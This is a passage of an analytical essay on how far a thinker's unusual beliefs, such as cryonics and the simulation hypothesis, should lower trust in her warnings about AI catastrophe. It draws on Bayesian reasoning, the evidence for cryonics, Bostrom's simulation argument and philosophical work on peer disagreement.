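Lost trust can also recover. Suppose a second writer, Paul, who has no known odd beliefs and starts with 50 per cent trust, independently reaches the same conclusion as Ruth. The probability of the claim then rises from 4.6 to 22 per cent, and trust in Ruth recovers from 7 to 17 per cent, because she is now more likely to have been right. McGrew argues that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" credibility in this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that people's trust in a source similarly fell after an unlikely report, recovered as others agreed, and fell again when the sources turned out to share a school of thought. If Paul had learned about AI from Ruth, his warning would add much less support.

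The listener can't simply count a second odd belief as another fourfold reduction. McGrew argues in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* that a man who tells several stories about meeting celebrities loses credibility chiefly because the meetings would have been independent of each other.

### Worthless witnesses and wrong ones

As with the railway messages, a listener who loses all trust in Ruth returns to his prior of 2 per cent and goes no lower. He would go below it only if he thought Ruth was anti-reliable, meaning more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one of two cars leads the customer to think the other is better.

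Suppose the second kind of thinker gives the warning 5 per cent of the time if it is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. A listener who is certain that Ruth is this kind of thinker should halve his odds that the warning is true, which lowers the probability from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. If he is unsure which kind she is, then with these figures her warning should lower the probability only if he puts the chance that she is reliable below about 8 per cent.

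A person can be wrong more often than chance only if their beliefs are somehow connected to the facts. A dishonest car dealer, for example, knows which car is worse and has a reason to hide it. A belief in cryonics doesn't imply any similar knowledge or motive. The most likely way for a believer in cryonics to be wrong more often than chance is contrarianism. If informed people are mostly right, someone who adopts ideas because informed people reject them will mostly adopt false ones. But then the evidence against those ideas is the informed people's rejection, and a listener who already knows what they think learns nothing more from the contrarian.

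People sometimes believe a claim less after learning that it came from an unreliable source. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants rated a claim without knowing its source, then rated it again after learning who had made it. When the source was unreliable, such as a drug addict recommending valium for a cough, their ratings fell by 0.7 points in the Swedish sample and 1.7 in the replication. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that people can treat a source as anti-reliable, meaning that its claims count as evidence for the opposite. A simpler explanation may be that readers assume a competent person stands behind an unattributed claim, and drop that assumption when they learn the source. If so, they are right to lower their rating, just as someone who had vaguely heard that "experts" fear AI would be right to reconsider on learning that the only expert was unreliable.

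### When the listener can check

So far, the listener has had only Ruth's word. MIRI claims that argument "screens off" authority. In probability theory, one fact screens off another when it makes the other irrelevant. If the traveller's colleague sends a photograph of the departure board with her message, he can see that the railway has cancelled the train. Her habit of misreading boards then no longer affects his estimate, although it mattered a great deal when he had only her message.

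A published argument, like the photograph, can be judged without trusting its author. Suppose an engineer reads Ruth's case in full and judges that an argument this good is ten times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Her probability that the claim is true then rises from 2 per cent to 17 per cent. The result is the same whether Ruth has paid to have her head frozen or thinks cryonics is a fraud, because the calculation includes no probabilities about Ruth. An engineer who finds a fatal gap in the argument should likewise ignore it, however sensible its writer is.

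Checking an argument seldom removes all need to trust the person who made it. A reader can follow every step without knowing that the argument leaves out facts that would undermine it, and a careless writer is more likely to have missed such facts. Ruth's side beliefs therefore still matter a little, both because she may have left something out and for any step that rests on her experience. The engineer can rely on Ruth even less by reading her opponents, who have good reason to point out what she omitted.

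After reading a thinker's argument, a layman may still have almost as much reason to consider her odd beliefs as he did before. If he is as easy to persuade as Cegłowski's householder, he still has to decide whom to trust. He can ask whether people able to check the argument have done so, and what they concluded. He would still be relying on testimony, but from people who may not share her odd beliefs.

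### What remains when an argument fails

A listener who decides that Ruth's argument is unsound still has to put some probability on an AI catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote down the general rule for such cases. All three were at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and one of them is the Toby Ord who later wrote *The Precipice*. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the rule is:

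P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A).

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with reassuring arguments. Suppose experts publish a report that estimates the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the disaster if it does, the chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

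Their main examples came from particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A study behind the safety report for an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one such disaster at less than two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the study had calculated. The argument did have a gap. It treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but observers can only find themselves in places that have survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate was still extremely low. Bostrom's simulation argument also depends on reasoning about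 which observers we should expect to be. In this one case, at least, the habit of thought that critics find most suspicious in him helped find a mistake that physicists had missed.

The same formula applies to warnings about AI, with very different numbers. Suppose Ruth's argument, if sound, would make a catastrophe 40 per cent likely. The listener gives it a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 2 per cent without it. The total is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 5.8 per cent. If her belief in cryonics makes him halve the chance that her argument is sound, the total falls to 3.9 per cent. If he rejects the argument completely, it is 2 per cent, because a catastrophe could still happen in a way Ruth never considered. *Big Bang, Low Bar* mentions, for example, that less powerful AI might also threaten humanity's existence.

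The remainder, P(X|not A), is the hardest part to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for accelerators. For AI it is effectively the prior, so people who disagree about the prior will also disagree about the remainder. They can make it matter less by finding separate arguments for the same conclusion, because several arguments are less likely to all be flawed than one is.

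The formula also limits how confident anyone should be. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. If someone's argument makes extinction 99 per cent certain, and a listener gives the argument an even chance of being sound and otherwise puts the risk at 2 per cent, his overall estimate should be about 50 per cent. A side belief that lowers his confidence in the argument will therefore reduce his estimate by more percentage points if the advocate claims extinction is nearly certain than if the advocate says only that the risk is serious. The same rule applies to a critic's technical argument that no such catastrophe can happen. If that argument has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and the risk would be 10 per cent if it failed, the listener should still put the risk at 1 per cent.

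## Whether cryonics and simulation theory are mistakes

Ruth's listener trusted her less for believing in cryonics but didn't know whether she was wrong. The critics' second premise is that beliefs like hers are mistakes. Whether they are depends on the evidence for cryonics and the simulation hypothesis, and on how confident the believer is. Somebody who is sure that doctors will revive the frozen dead makes a much bolder claim than somebody who gives it one chance in twenty.

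### What cryonics needs

Cryonics works only if four conditions all hold. The procedure must preserve the fine structure of the brain, and that structure must contain the person's memories and character. Somebody must find a way to bring the person back from it, and an organisation must keep the body cold until then.

Laboratories already store sperm, eggs and corneas by vitrification, which means adding enough cryoprotectant that the water in the tissue sets like glass instead of forming ice. Whole organs are much harder to preserve this way. In *About Cryonics*, advocates admit that cryoprotectants poison tissue after long exposure and that large organs can crack because their parts cool at different speeds.

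The best-preserved animal brains have gone through a different process, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy of 21st Century Medicine developed on rabbits and pigs. A chemical fixative locks the proteins in place before the cryoprotectant goes in. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), this preserves the brain's connections, the shape and position of its supporting cells, and probably the arrangement of its large molecules. But the fixative kills the tissue, so nobody could revive such a brain by warming it. Few cryonics patients have had this treatment, and their brains have often gone without blood for some time before preservation, which can kill cells and destroy connections.

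There is fairly good evidence that long-term memories do not need continuous brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain's electrical activity ceases. *Structural brain preservation*, a review by supporters of the idea, points out that these patients usually wake with their memories and personality intact. However, they were cooled, not frozen. The closest thing to a direct test of freezing used the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which still showed a learned behaviour after vitrification and revival. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by a researcher who ran that experiment, notes that nobody has independently replicated it and that the worm has about 300 neurons, against roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

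### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They wrote to people who had published on the physical basis of memory and to people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference, offered them all payment, and received 312 responses. In one question, they asked for the probability that a brain successfully preserved by the aldehyde method "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

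The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers bunched around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The memory specialists were more doubtful than the conference group, with a median of 30 per cent against 50, though the difference could be due to chance. Respondents also considered whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain closely enough to behave exactly as the original would. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that someone could in theory build one from a preserved brain and reproduce the animal's memories. The figure rose to 62 per cent if researchers had recorded the brain's activity beforehand.

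These figures are surprisingly high for an idea that critics treat as crankery, but they need some discounting. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group replied, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many took part because of their views on preserving brains. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer. Most importantly, the researchers told respondents to assume that the preservation had gone perfectly, so the 41 per cent applies to one requirement of cryonics under the best conditions, not to the chance that cryonics will work.

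Cryobiologists, who study life at low temperatures, are the experts on the freezing step of cryonics, and their professional body has long been hostile to the practice. A by-law of September 1982, reproduced in Cryonics Archive's *Cold War*, let the governors of the Society for Cryobiology refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead in order to revive them. In the accompanying policy statement, reprinted in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), the Society took the position that "cadaver freezing is not science" and that the knowledge needed to revive whole mammals after freezing did not exist. The Society repealed the by-law in December 2017, but in a new statement the following year it called the practice "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

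Because sympathetic cryobiologists risked expulsion, their earlier silence is weaker evidence than it looks, but the Society reached much the same verdict after it dropped the rule. Nobody has yet revived a mammal from the temperatures cryonics uses. Still, the verdict is narrower than critics sometimes assume, because cryobiologists deny that present knowledge supports revival but have not shown that no future technology could achieve it. The *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics* calls cryonics "a legitimate science-based endeavor". Its signatories come from fields as far apart as neuroscience and theology, and signing did not commit them to a particular chance of success.

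### Waiting for a century

The median respondent to the neuroscientists' survey gave even odds that somebody would emulate a human brain by 2125. If revival happens through emulation, a person who dies today has to stay in storage for about a hundred years. An organisation with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent.

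Cryonics has a poor early record. Robert Ettinger, whose book started the movement in 1964, imagined surgeon-machines that would spend decades or centuries repairing frozen brains cell by cell. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes how the Cryonics Society of California began work in 1967. Its first patient, James Bedford, is still stored at Alcor, but the society ran out of money and let several other bodies thaw.

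To get a single figure for cryonics, one can multiply the probabilities of the four parts, provided that each assumes the earlier ones hold. Suppose a doubter gives 30 per cent to adequate preservation under real conditions, 10 per cent to the memories being there, 40 per cent to revival and 37 per cent to the organisation lasting. The product is about 0.4 per cent. An optimist who gives 70, 75, 70 and 70 per cent gets 26 per cent. The two figures for the memories come from the survey's two camps, and the others are guesses. The typical LessWrong answer of 10 per cent lies inside this range.

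Revival by emulation would mean running a perfect copy of someone's mind on a computer. Philosophers disagree about whether that person would survive or somebody else would have her memories. No experiment will answer this question, so two people could agree on every scientific point and still value cryonics very differently.

### Bostrom's formula

The simulation hypothesis has almost no laboratory evidence for or against it. People take it seriously because of Bostrom's argument of 2003, which concerns ancestor simulations, meaning simulations that an advanced civilisation runs of its own history, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. It relies on a formula for the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in such simulations:

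f = pNH ÷ (pNH + H)

Here p is the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach a "posthuman" stage, with the powerful computers that physics already seems to allow. N is the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. The numerator is the number of simulated people and the denominator is the number of all people, simulated or not. H cancels, leaving f = pN ÷ (pN + 1).

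If one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman (p = 0.1), and one posthuman civilisation in a hundred runs a million simulations while the others run none, then the average number of simulations per posthuman civilisation, N, is 10,000. So pN is 1,000, and f, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated, is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9 per cent. Bostrom thinks a million is far too low. He estimates that a computer using one planet's resources could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a second with less than a millionth of its power. If he is right, f is close to 1 unless p or N is almost zero.

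Bostrom's argument leaves three options: civilisations like ours nearly always die out before they can run ancestor simulations, those that survive hardly ever run them, or nearly everyone like us is simulated and so, almost certainly, are we. The argument does not show which is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability", declines to name a figure, and adds that many people who find one option obviously right are overconfident. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites an earlier figure of about 20 per cent. Newspaper readers had some reason to think Bostrom more confident, because the subtitle of his popular version, *The Simulation Argument* (Times Higher Education Supplement, 2003), called the probability "quite high".

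The formula contained a mistake that went unnoticed for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, showed that H cancels only if civilisations that run simulations have had about as many people as those that do not. If one civilisation dies out after 1,000 billion people have lived, and another becomes posthuman after 10 billion and runs ten simulations of its past, the formula puts the simulated share of all people at 83 per cent. The correct share is 9 per cent, or 100 billion of 1,110 billion.

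Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs to the simulation argument. One assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, such as more than a million. The other compares only people who live at a similar point in history, close to the invention of the computer. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* later tried to express both repairs in formal logic, found further errors, and gave corrected versions that its author considers much less impressive. These problems don't refute the general idea, since a very large number of simulations (N) can make up for a moderate difference in population. But treating the three options as a theorem overlooks the assumptions about technology and population behind them.

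### From most people to oneself

Even if most people like us are simulated, concluding that we probably are too requires a further assumption, which Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information that sets you apart from them, then your confidence that you live in one should be x. Similarly, a patient who knows only that 90 per cent of the people in a trial received the placebo should be 90 per cent confident of having received it.

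Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, objects that the indifference principle leads to contradictions when applied to other properties. Suppose a woman stubbed her toe last night and no other human has had exactly that experience. Call someone a "suman" if she is either a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who has not. Almost no simulated person has had it, so if more than 90 per cent of people are simulated, more than 85 per cent are sumans. Under the principle, the woman should then be over 90 per cent sure that she is simulated and over 85 per cent sure that she is a suman. She can be both only if she never had the experience, so she has to be at least 75 per cent sure that she did not stub her toe, even though she knows she did.

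The obvious reply is that her memory of the toe is evidence about whether she is a suman but not about whether she is simulated. Weatherson answers that no purely formal rule separates the two properties, because each can be defined in terms of the other. He also doubts that our evidence is neutral about whether we are simulated. On one view of perception, seeing a real dagger gives a person different evidence from hallucinating one, even if the two feel identical. If so, a human who sees a dagger has evidence that a simulated person lacks. He concludes that someone who knows that most people like her are not human may still rationally be confident that she is, though he does not claim that she must be.

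Bostrom defends the principle by arguing that if simulated and unsimulated people all guessed that they lived early in history, before the simulations, almost all of them would be wrong. This is a strong reply for people whose only evidence is how many people are simulated and how many are not. It is weaker against Weatherson, who denies that humans are in that position.

Jonathan Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, finds a different inconsistency. Bostrom trusts our evidence about how powerful computers could be, yet treats us as having no good evidence about what our bodies are made of. Someone who may be simulated has equal reason to doubt both. Bostrom replies to such objections that either we live in a simulation, in which case his third option is true, or we do not, in which case our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works. Birch's point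 survives this reply because, in the second case, Bostrom still needs the indifference principle to get from "most people are simulated" to "we probably are", and that principle applies only if we lack evidence about what our bodies are made of.

### Whether a simulated person could be conscious

The formula also counts simulated people as people, which assumes that a computer running a detailed model of a brain would have experiences. But simulating a storm does not make the computer wet, and consciousness may likewise depend on a brain's physical material as well as its pattern of activity. If so, ancestor simulations contain no conscious people.

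The philosopher David Chalmers takes the simulation hypothesis more seriously than most people do. In a 2024 reply to commentators on his book *Reality+*, he argues that the objects around us would be real even in a simulation, that we cannot know we are not in one, and that a person could live a good life there. The first thesis makes the hypothesis less alarming, since a table would be real even if it were made of computation. In another exchange, Chalmers answers the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that there are many humanlike simulated people. Godfrey-Smith questions whether anyone could simulate a brain perfectly, whether simulators would want to, and whether consciousness can run on any suitable material.

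Neither side has a test for consciousness that the other accepts. This uncertainty makes the simulation hypothesis less likely but doesn't rule it out. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that computers can be conscious, and a one in three chance that Bostrom's third option is true if they can, should put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 17 per cent. That is close to the typical answer on LessWrong, and it requires no exotic steps beyond those Bostrom defends in academic journals.

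### Claims that physics has refuted the simulation hypothesis

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), a group of physicists argue that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". They draw on the mathematics of undecidability, which shows that no step-by-step procedure can answer every question of certain kinds, even though each has a definite answer. They argue that a complete theory of physics must contain truths that no such procedure can reach, and that a computer could reproduce only the part that follows rules.

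The argument appears to confuse predicting a system with running it. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die, yet any laptop can run the game. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) makes the same objection in general terms. Undecidable statements limit what we can know about the universe. To show that no computer could run it, physicists would have to find a natural process that computes something no ordinary computer can, and nobody has found one.

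The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated in 2025 that simulating our universe would take so many resources that the simulation hypothesis is nearly impossible. Bostrom replies that simulators need to fill in only what somebody looks at, as computer games do. In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that a common method on classical computers struggles with certain quantum systems. Some newspapers took this as proof that we do not live in a simulation, but the simulators could use quantum computers. Silas Beane and colleagues suggested looking for signs of a simulation's grid in the directions of very energetic cosmic rays. They acknowledged that physicists already have ways of removing such traces from their own simulations.

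These replies are fair, but they make the hypothesis hard to test. If simulators can hide every flaw, no physical measurement is likely to count strongly against it, and passing such tests does little to support it. Bostrom accepts that he knows of no simple experiment that would decide between his three options, but he points out that indirect evidence could still change their probabilities. For example, discovering a danger that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation would make extinction more likely and simulation less likely.

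### A 5 per cent chance and a monthly payment

The LessWrong surveys suggest that many people who sign up for cryonics think it will probably fail. Corey Turnbull, a member of the Cryonics Society of Canada, said in CMAJ's *Spending eternity in liquid nitrogen* (2012) that he saw no evidence that cryonics had strong odds of success.

Suppose Nadia, who is 35, thinks cryonics has a 5 per cent chance of working. She pays $50 a month for membership and for the life insurance that will cover the procedure, which comes to $30,000 over 50 years. Leaving aside interest, the purchase makes sense on her estimate if she would pay $30,000 ÷ 0.05, or $600,000, for a certain revival. Many people would pay that for a second life if they had the money. Others would not want to wake up among strangers in a society they might hate, and would rather leave the $30,000 to their children.

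Her purchase reflects her values and her budget as well as her beliefs. If the true chance were 0.05 per cent, a hundred times lower, the same purchase would make sense only to someone who valued revival at $60 million or more. Her mistake would then be a bad estimate of a small probability, which a critic could dispute by going through the four requirements with her. It would be a worse sign if she had never considered those requirements, or if she would pay anyone who promised her a large enough reward, however unlikely.

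If cryonics turned out not to work, that would be only weak evidence that Nadia's judgement was worse than a sceptic's. She gave failure a 95 per cent chance, and a sceptic who gave cryonics a 0.1 per cent chance of working gave failure 99.9 per cent, so the likelihood ratio would favour the sceptic by only about 1.05 to 1. Against a believer who was 90 per cent sure of revival, it would favour the sceptic by about 10 to 1. If cryonics did work, the ratio would favour Nadia over the sceptic by 50 to 1. Nobody will learn the answer for a very long time, so critics have to judge her on her reasons.

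### Unusual, unsupported or refuted

Some predictions by advocates of cryonics have proved false. Ettinger expected large freezer programmes to spread around the world soon, but none appeared in the 1970s. The belief that today's patients will probably live again is unsupported, though nobody has refuted it. Revival can't be more likely than any step it requires, and the median neuroscientist puts the chance of building an emulation from a perfectly preserved brain at only 40 per cent. Anyone who thinks revival is probable therefore disagrees with the median neuroscientist as well as with the cryobiologists. Giving cryonics a few per cent chance of working is unusual but conflicts with nothing either group has established.

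Bostrom's argument does not justify certainty that we live in a simulation. Giving the hypothesis a probability of 10 or 20 per cent is a contestable judgement, because it depends on an indifference principle that philosophers still dispute and a theory of consciousness that nobody can test. No direct observation supports it. It would also be a mistake to treat the 2025 undecidability paper as proof that the hypothesis is false.

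The critics' second premise therefore holds for people who are confident that cryonics works or that the world is simulated, but nobody has shown that it holds for people who give either idea a small probability. Ruth expected doctors to revive the dead. If she had only thought cryonics worth trying for a 5 per cent chance of revival, her listener would have had much less reason to count her belief as an error.

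## Judging a thinker by questions that are themselves disputed

Ruth's listener thinks cryonics will fail, and he trusted her less for expecting it to work. Ruth could likewise give less weight to his doubts about AI, because she thinks he has misjudged cryonics. Each would be marking the other down on a disputed question by assuming that their own answer was right.

### The horse race

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006, published in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 2007), Adam Elga asks how far people should change their minds when somebody they respect reaches the opposite conclusion. He imagines you and a friend judging a race between Horse A and Horse B. Before the race, you think that if the two of you disagree, each is equally likely to be mistaken, which makes her what Elga calls an epistemic peer. You then become confident that A won, and she becomes just as confident that B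 did. Elga argues that you should think each of you has a 50 per cent chance of being right, a position he calls the equal weight view.

Suppose you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident in your own verdict whenever you and another judge disagreed about who won a race. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would conclude that you were the better judge. But you would have reached that conclusion only by comparing her answers with yours, without learning who won any of the races. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Elga adds that it would be absurd even if you really were the better judge, because comparing answers could not reveal that.

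The same applies to cryonics. If the listener considered Ruth his equal on future technology before he knew what she thought about cryonics, their disagreement doesn't show that she is the worse judge, because he could just as easily be the one who is wrong.

Elga allows you to give some people's opinions more weight than others'. In general, when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before reasoning about the question, of being right in a disagreement with that person in these circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you can favour your own answer on a hot day.

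The absurdity of an answer can also be evidence that it is wrong. Suppose two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and he calculates $28 each while she calculates $280. He can be confident that she has made a mistake, because answers that strike him as insane are usually wrong. But if she finds his answer equally insane, and each of them has had to back down about half the time in such cases, he should go back to thinking they are equally likely to be right. Many people who sign up for cryonics find it absurd that others don't, so a critic who finds cryonics just as absurd can rely on that reaction only if similar reactions have proved reliable in the past.

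### Ann and Beth

The equal weight view seems too demanding. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about nearly every political and philosophical question, so anyone who gave all their views equal weight would have to give up most of their own convictions. Elga replies that people in such disputes seldom count their opponents as peers.

His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed related issues, such as whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get that question wrong too. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion and need not give Beth's opinion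 the same weight as her own.

A critic of AI warnings can argue the same way. If he thinks Ruth is wrong about cryonics, the simulation hypothesis and colonising the galaxy, and that these all call for the same kind of judgement as AI does, he need not treat her as a peer on AI. But Ruth can reason the same way about him. Elga's account is about what Ann should believe, given what she already thinks. It doesn't help a bystander like Josh Marshall, who has no firm opinion on the allied issues and wants to know whom to trust.

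One objection is that Ann is assuming she is right about the allied issues, which Beth also disputes, when she should treat the whole cluster as one large question and ask how likely Beth is to be right about it. Elga answers that if Ann set aside her views on all these issues, she would have nothing definite left to judge Beth by. You can set aside what the tabloids have told you about Jennifer Lopez and still say what you think of her, because their influence on your opinions is easy to separate out, but you can't do the same with your belief that the Earth exists. Ann's views on souls, rights and suffering make up a large part of her moral outlook and affect her opinion of which abilities make someone good at ethics. She may know that Beth is excellent at mathematics and film criticism, but without those views she can't say whether that makes Beth a better judge of ethics.

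This reply spares Ann from suspending judgement about abortion, but it doesn't show that she was right to judge Beth less reliable. It also works only for very deep disagreements. Elga accepts that if the two women shared most of their political outlook and differed only on abortion and a few linked questions, Ann might have to give Beth's opinion significant weight. Most disputes about AI seem closer to that case. Cegłowski and Yudkowsky both accept ordinary physics, know how computers work and think overconfidence is a fault, so they agree on enough for each to judge the other's reliability.

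Philosophers remain divided over Elga's view. *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a 2025 paper, reports a largely negative reception for the wider family of theories that includes it. According to Feldman and Warfield's summary in *Disagreement* (2010), Elga later came to think that a rule of always moving towards one's peers is incoherent when applied to disputes about the rule itself, and he exempted those disputes. The argument from the horse race doesn't depend on how the debate over his view ends. Even philosophers who reject equal weight mostly accept that you should lose confidence when someone equally good at arithmetic gets a different answer to a sum.

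### What has to be set aside

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, the philosopher David Christensen proposes a principle he calls Independence. It says that when someone disagrees with you about a claim and you are deciding whether to change your mind, you should assess that person without relying on the reasoning behind your own opinion of the claim. Otherwise you could dismiss any number of experts by saying that the claim is true, so they must be wrong.

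It is hard to say how much of your own reasoning to set aside when judging another thinker. Almost everything a person believes supports everything else to some degree, so if you set all of it aside you could not assess anyone. Christensen suggests setting aside only what is in dispute. Suppose two friends agree that each owes $42.87 before rounding up to the nearest dollar, but one insists that the final share is $45. The other may use the agreed figure as evidence that she has made a mistake.

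In a later paper, *Formulating Independence*, Christensen distinguishes relying on a piece of reasoning from relying on facts about it. If you know that your friend often goes wrong when a bill contains sevens, and tonight's has three of them, you can take that into account when judging their answer. You would be using the figures on the bill, but not your own total.

These distinctions help decide when cryonics is fair evidence against Ruth. Suppose the listener rejects cryonics because he thinks only a superintelligent machine could repair a frozen brain and nobody will ever build one. He would then be using his own answer about AI to mark Ruth down on AI. This is a real possibility, since Cegłowski counts raising the dead among the things believers expect of a superintelligence. If he instead rejects cryonics because the brain decays before anyone can preserve it, his reason has nothing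 to do with AI, and using it would not break the rule for that question.

Ruth disputes that reason too, so he would still be assuming he was right about cryonics. He can avoid this by using facts that she would accept. He could ask how sure she is, whether she knows what cryobiologists think, and whether she has allowed for the chance that the storage company will fail. If she is certain of revival and has never considered these things, she has reasoned badly by standards that most rationalists share. He could also use statistics. In the worked example, he trusted her less because her belief was four times as common among unreliable thinkers. If somebody had measured that ratio, he could use it without deciding whether cryonics works. A good test is whether he could explain his distrust to Ruth without first convincing her that cryonics won't work.

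### Seventeen disagreements in a row

Christensen agrees that a long list of odd beliefs can count against a thinker even if each one is open to dispute, and he uses almanacs to show how. Suppose 99 per cent of almanacs get 98 per cent of their facts right, and the rest, from a careless publisher, get only 1 per cent right. You have good reason to think yours came from a reliable publisher. You know nothing about a stranger's copy, and it contradicts yours on one yes-or-no fact. Your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98 to 60 per cent, because most such conflicts are between two good almanacs, one of which contains a rare mistake.

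If the stranger's almanac also contradicts yours on a second fact, your confidence in the first answer should rise again, to 93 per cent. Two good almanacs seldom disagree twice in a row, so he probably has a bad one. After 17 disagreements, the number in Christensen's example, you can be practically certain that he does. You need a separate reason to trust your publisher more than his, but you don't have to assume that any of your 17 answers is right.

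A critic who disagrees with Ruth about a dozen things can reason in this way if he has a separate reason to think he is less likely than she is to be badly confused. Christensen thinks most people are entitled to be very sure that they are not wildly irrational, and surer of this about themselves than about a stranger. But Ruth is just as sure about herself. If both reason like this, each will conclude that the other has the bad almanac, and a bystander will learn only that one of them probably does. The disagreements also have to be largely independent, and a dozen beliefs that rest on the same few ideas would not be.

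Christensen also considers a man in a foil hat who thinks that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis told him so. The man disputes so much that you have hardly any undisputed beliefs by which to judge him. Christensen argues that you needn't change your mind just because you can't prove to such a person that you are the saner one. You should move towards someone's opinion to the extent that you have good independent reasons to trust their judgement, and you have almost none for trusting his. With Ruth, the listener may have several, such as her education and her record on other technical questions.

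### Trusting only those who agree

Elga accepts that, in practice, his account means deferring most to advisers who share your views on related matters. He denies that this amounts to ignoring the other side. He says everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and the only question is how much the fact of disagreement alone should change their views. Still, a group whose members all choose advisers this way will have trouble finding a mistake they all share.

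Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear other relevant voices, perhaps by accident, from echo chambers, where somebody has actively discredited those voices so that members distrust all outside sources. Someone in a bubble may only need to hear the other side, but someone in an echo chamber may hear it and take it as one more sign that outsiders can't be trusted.

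Sensible people sometimes do something similar on a small scale. Christensen discusses an example from the philosopher Andrew Moon in which Boris has a source, Cho, whom he knows to be reliable. Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn, about whom Boris knows nothing else, then says that Peggy isn't there, and Boris ignores him. This seems reasonable, and Christensen agrees, because Boris has separate grounds for trusting Cho. But if Boris trusted Cho only because they agreed about most things, he would be letting Cho decide both what he believes and whom he listens to, and nothing Quinn said could correct him.

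Both sides of the AI debate have told their audiences whom to distrust. Yudkowsky describes a careful student of quantum mechanics as someone who listens to the physicists who mock the theory Yudkowsky prefers and "correctly assess[es] that these physicists are not to be trusted". Cegłowski warned his listeners against the geniuses of their own industry. Neither remark is enough to make an echo chamber. LessWrong readers argued with Yudkowsky about the theory in the comments on his post.

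The danger is greatest where outsiders can't test anyone's expertise. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if only experts can recognise other experts, because it has no test that a novice could apply and no link to another subject that has one. A beginner who picks a bad guide there may then pick more bad guides on the first one's advice. Nobody can yet check a claim about what a superintelligent machine would do. But the subject is linked to testable ones, such as how fast AI systems improve and how well people predict it, so a novice has some way of checking the guides.

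### A critic who goes to church

The critics' reasoning about cryonics can also be applied, step for step, to someone who thinks the fear of AI catastrophe is exaggerated. Joseph, an engineer who builds AI systems, holds this view, and he is also a Catholic. Ruth, an atheist, thinks that he is wrong about the most important question there is, and that someone who believes in miracles on weak evidence probably weighs evidence badly elsewhere. She therefore discounts his opinion of AI.

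Joseph's faith might be part of his argument about AI. He might think that no machine can have a mind because only God gives souls, or that God would not let humanity die out. Ruth can then dispute those arguments directly. But if his reasons concern the limits of current engineering, his religion matters only if religious engineers are worse than other engineers at judging those limits, and Ruth needs evidence for that. Her belief that God does not exist is not enough, because Joseph disputes it.

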